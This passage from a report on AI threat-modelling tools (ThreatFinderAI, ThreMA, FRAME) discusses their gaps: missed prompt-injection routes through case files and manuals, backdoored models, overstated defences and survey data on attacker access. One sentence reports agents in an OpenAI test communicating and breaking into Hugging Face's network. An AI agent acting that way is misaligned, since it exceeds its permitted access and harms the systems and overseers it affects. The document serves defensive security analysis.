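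If nobody adds the mail program to the diagram, none of the threats that depend on it will appear. ThreatFinderAI reduces such omissions by taking the engineer through every stage of the system's life, including data collection by the supplier of a ready-made model. An engineer may still forget a connection that a colleague added last week. Generating the diagram from the chatbot's configuration would be safer, because the configuration has to name every tool the model can call. The engineer would then only need to add what the configuration doesn't show, such as who writes the manuals.

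A more complete diagram produces a longer list of threats. Reviewing ThreMA's 1,000 threats at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and many people would give up. Filtering the list helps, but it can remove threats that should stay, as a law firm's case shows.

The firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters using customer records and case files. ThreatFinderAI identified ten assets, and focusing on confidentiality reduced these to four. The architect then concentrated on customer information and set aside the case files, which came from another company. Further filtering left three threats, all ways that confidential data might leak.

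Those threats were relevant, and the firm got sensible advice, such as removing names before sending text to the model. But an outsider might have written part of a case file, so the files were also a possible route for prompt injection. The architect judged the files by how much the firm needed to protect them, but their main danger was the harm they could do to the rest of the system. A filter should keep any input that can influence an important asset, even if the input has no value itself.

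### Behaviour that a model learned in training

A diagram shows which parts of a system can communicate, but not what a model has learned to do, so a model with a backdoor looks the same as one without. A diagram can also miss ways that parts of a system communicate. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a diagram of OpenAI's test would have shown no arrows between the agents or to Hugging Face's network, but the agents communicated with each other and broke into the network anyway.

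Designers can partly allow for this by treating the model itself as a possible attacker. They would ask what it could do with each of its permissions if it pursued some other aim, much as David C advises for models exposed to prompt injection. For example, the support chatbot might send out price lists without any instruction from a supplier. The same limit on recipients would help with or without such an instruction. This approach does not cover connections that the designers wrongly believe they have blocked, so they also have to test whether the isolation works.

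### Defences without evidence

ThreMA and ThreatFinderAI both suggest countermeasures, but each suggestion is only as good as the catalogue entry behind it. Staff at the law firm thought all the proposed measures were feasible and accepted that some would work imperfectly. ThreatFinderAI then estimated the remaining losses from the staff's guesses about how often failures would happen and what they would cost. Its middle estimate for lost customers was about 1.8 million Swiss francs. The report by von der Assen and colleagues describes such figures as annual, but staff assumed at most five losses of 500,000 francs in ten years, so the estimate must cover the whole decade. A simulation can show how uncertain such guesses are, but not whether the filter that removes names from letters works.

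FRAME comes closer to using evidence. In a demonstration, Shapira and colleagues multiply an attack's risk score by its success rate after adversarial training. If 30% of attacks still succeed, the score for the fake-review attack falls from 5.98 to 1.80. However, the original score already includes the success rate without the defence. If that rate was 80%, FRAME in effect treats the new rate as 24% (80% × 30%) instead of 30%, so the defence looks better than it did in the experiments.

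A tool would be more accurate if it replaced the old rate with the new one and used only rates from adaptive attacks, because designers' own tests often overstate how well a defence works. Where no adaptive test exists, the tool could still recommend the defence but leave the risk score unchanged.

### Attacks that need unusual access

A tool based on research papers may also fill its list with attacks that few real attackers could carry out. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI about the access that their systems give to outsiders. All six kinds of attack in the study were possible somewhere, but some needed access that was rare:

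| Attack | Respondents whose systems gave outsiders the necessary access |
| --- | --- |
| Evasion with full access to the model | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model's internals | 34.6% |
| Backdoor through direct access to training data | 4.7% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 37.3% |

Whether an attack is practical also depends on how many queries the system allows. Grosse and colleagues compared 11 papers on evasion attacks without access to the model's internals, and eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share set no limit.

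These figures support ranking threats by the access they need, as FRAME does. The experts who reviewed FRAME suggested adding a question about the number of queries, which would address one of the main mismatches in the survey. The figures are a poor reason to delete rare threats from a knowledge base, though. Only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders direct access that would let them plant a backdoor, but 48.1% adapted models from other organisations, and such a model could already contain one. The office spam filter is also unusual because strangers supply much of its training data, so its owners can learn little from an average across other systems.

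Grosse and colleagues collected their answers between April and July 2023, and the six attacks they covered did not include prompt injection. Any customer of a public chatbot has the access that prompt injection requires, because they can send it messages.

### Running the analysis again

A threat model starts to go out of date as soon as the system or the knowledge base changes. A firm that repeats the analysis once a year will, on average, check a new entry in the knowledge base against its systems six months after the entry appears. Running the analysis automatically after every change removes almost all of that delay. The run is short, so most of the remaining delay comes from people reviewing the results and testing the system.

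Reviewers can work much faster if the tool shows only what has changed. Suppose a new entry applies to 30 of the 100 components in ThreMA's example. Reviewing the 30 new threats at five minutes each would take two and a half hours, compared with about 86 hours for the whole list. A reasoner makes it easy to compare the old and new lists because it always derives the same conclusions from the same facts. A language model may reword or omit a threat on the second run, so someone has to work out whether anything has really changed. One solution is to let the language model help draft the system description and use fixed rules to produce the list.

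Rerunning the analysis helps little if the tool uses an old copy of its sources. ThreatFinderAI stores its threat catalogues as separate files, so somebody has to update them when the originals change. Shapira and colleagues designed FRAME's collection of attack results so that software can add new papers at regular intervals. They checked 50 of its records by hand and found an average accuracy of 80%, so automatic updates would add errors along with new attacks.

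The tool also has to record why analysts dismissed earlier warnings. Before the chatbot could send e-mail, an analyst might reasonably have marked hidden instructions in manuals as a minor threat, because the chatbot could reply only to customers. If the tool stores that reason as a condition, adding the mail program makes the condition false and the warning returns. The warning would stay hidden if the tool stored only the word "dismissed", even though the supplier could now receive the price lists.
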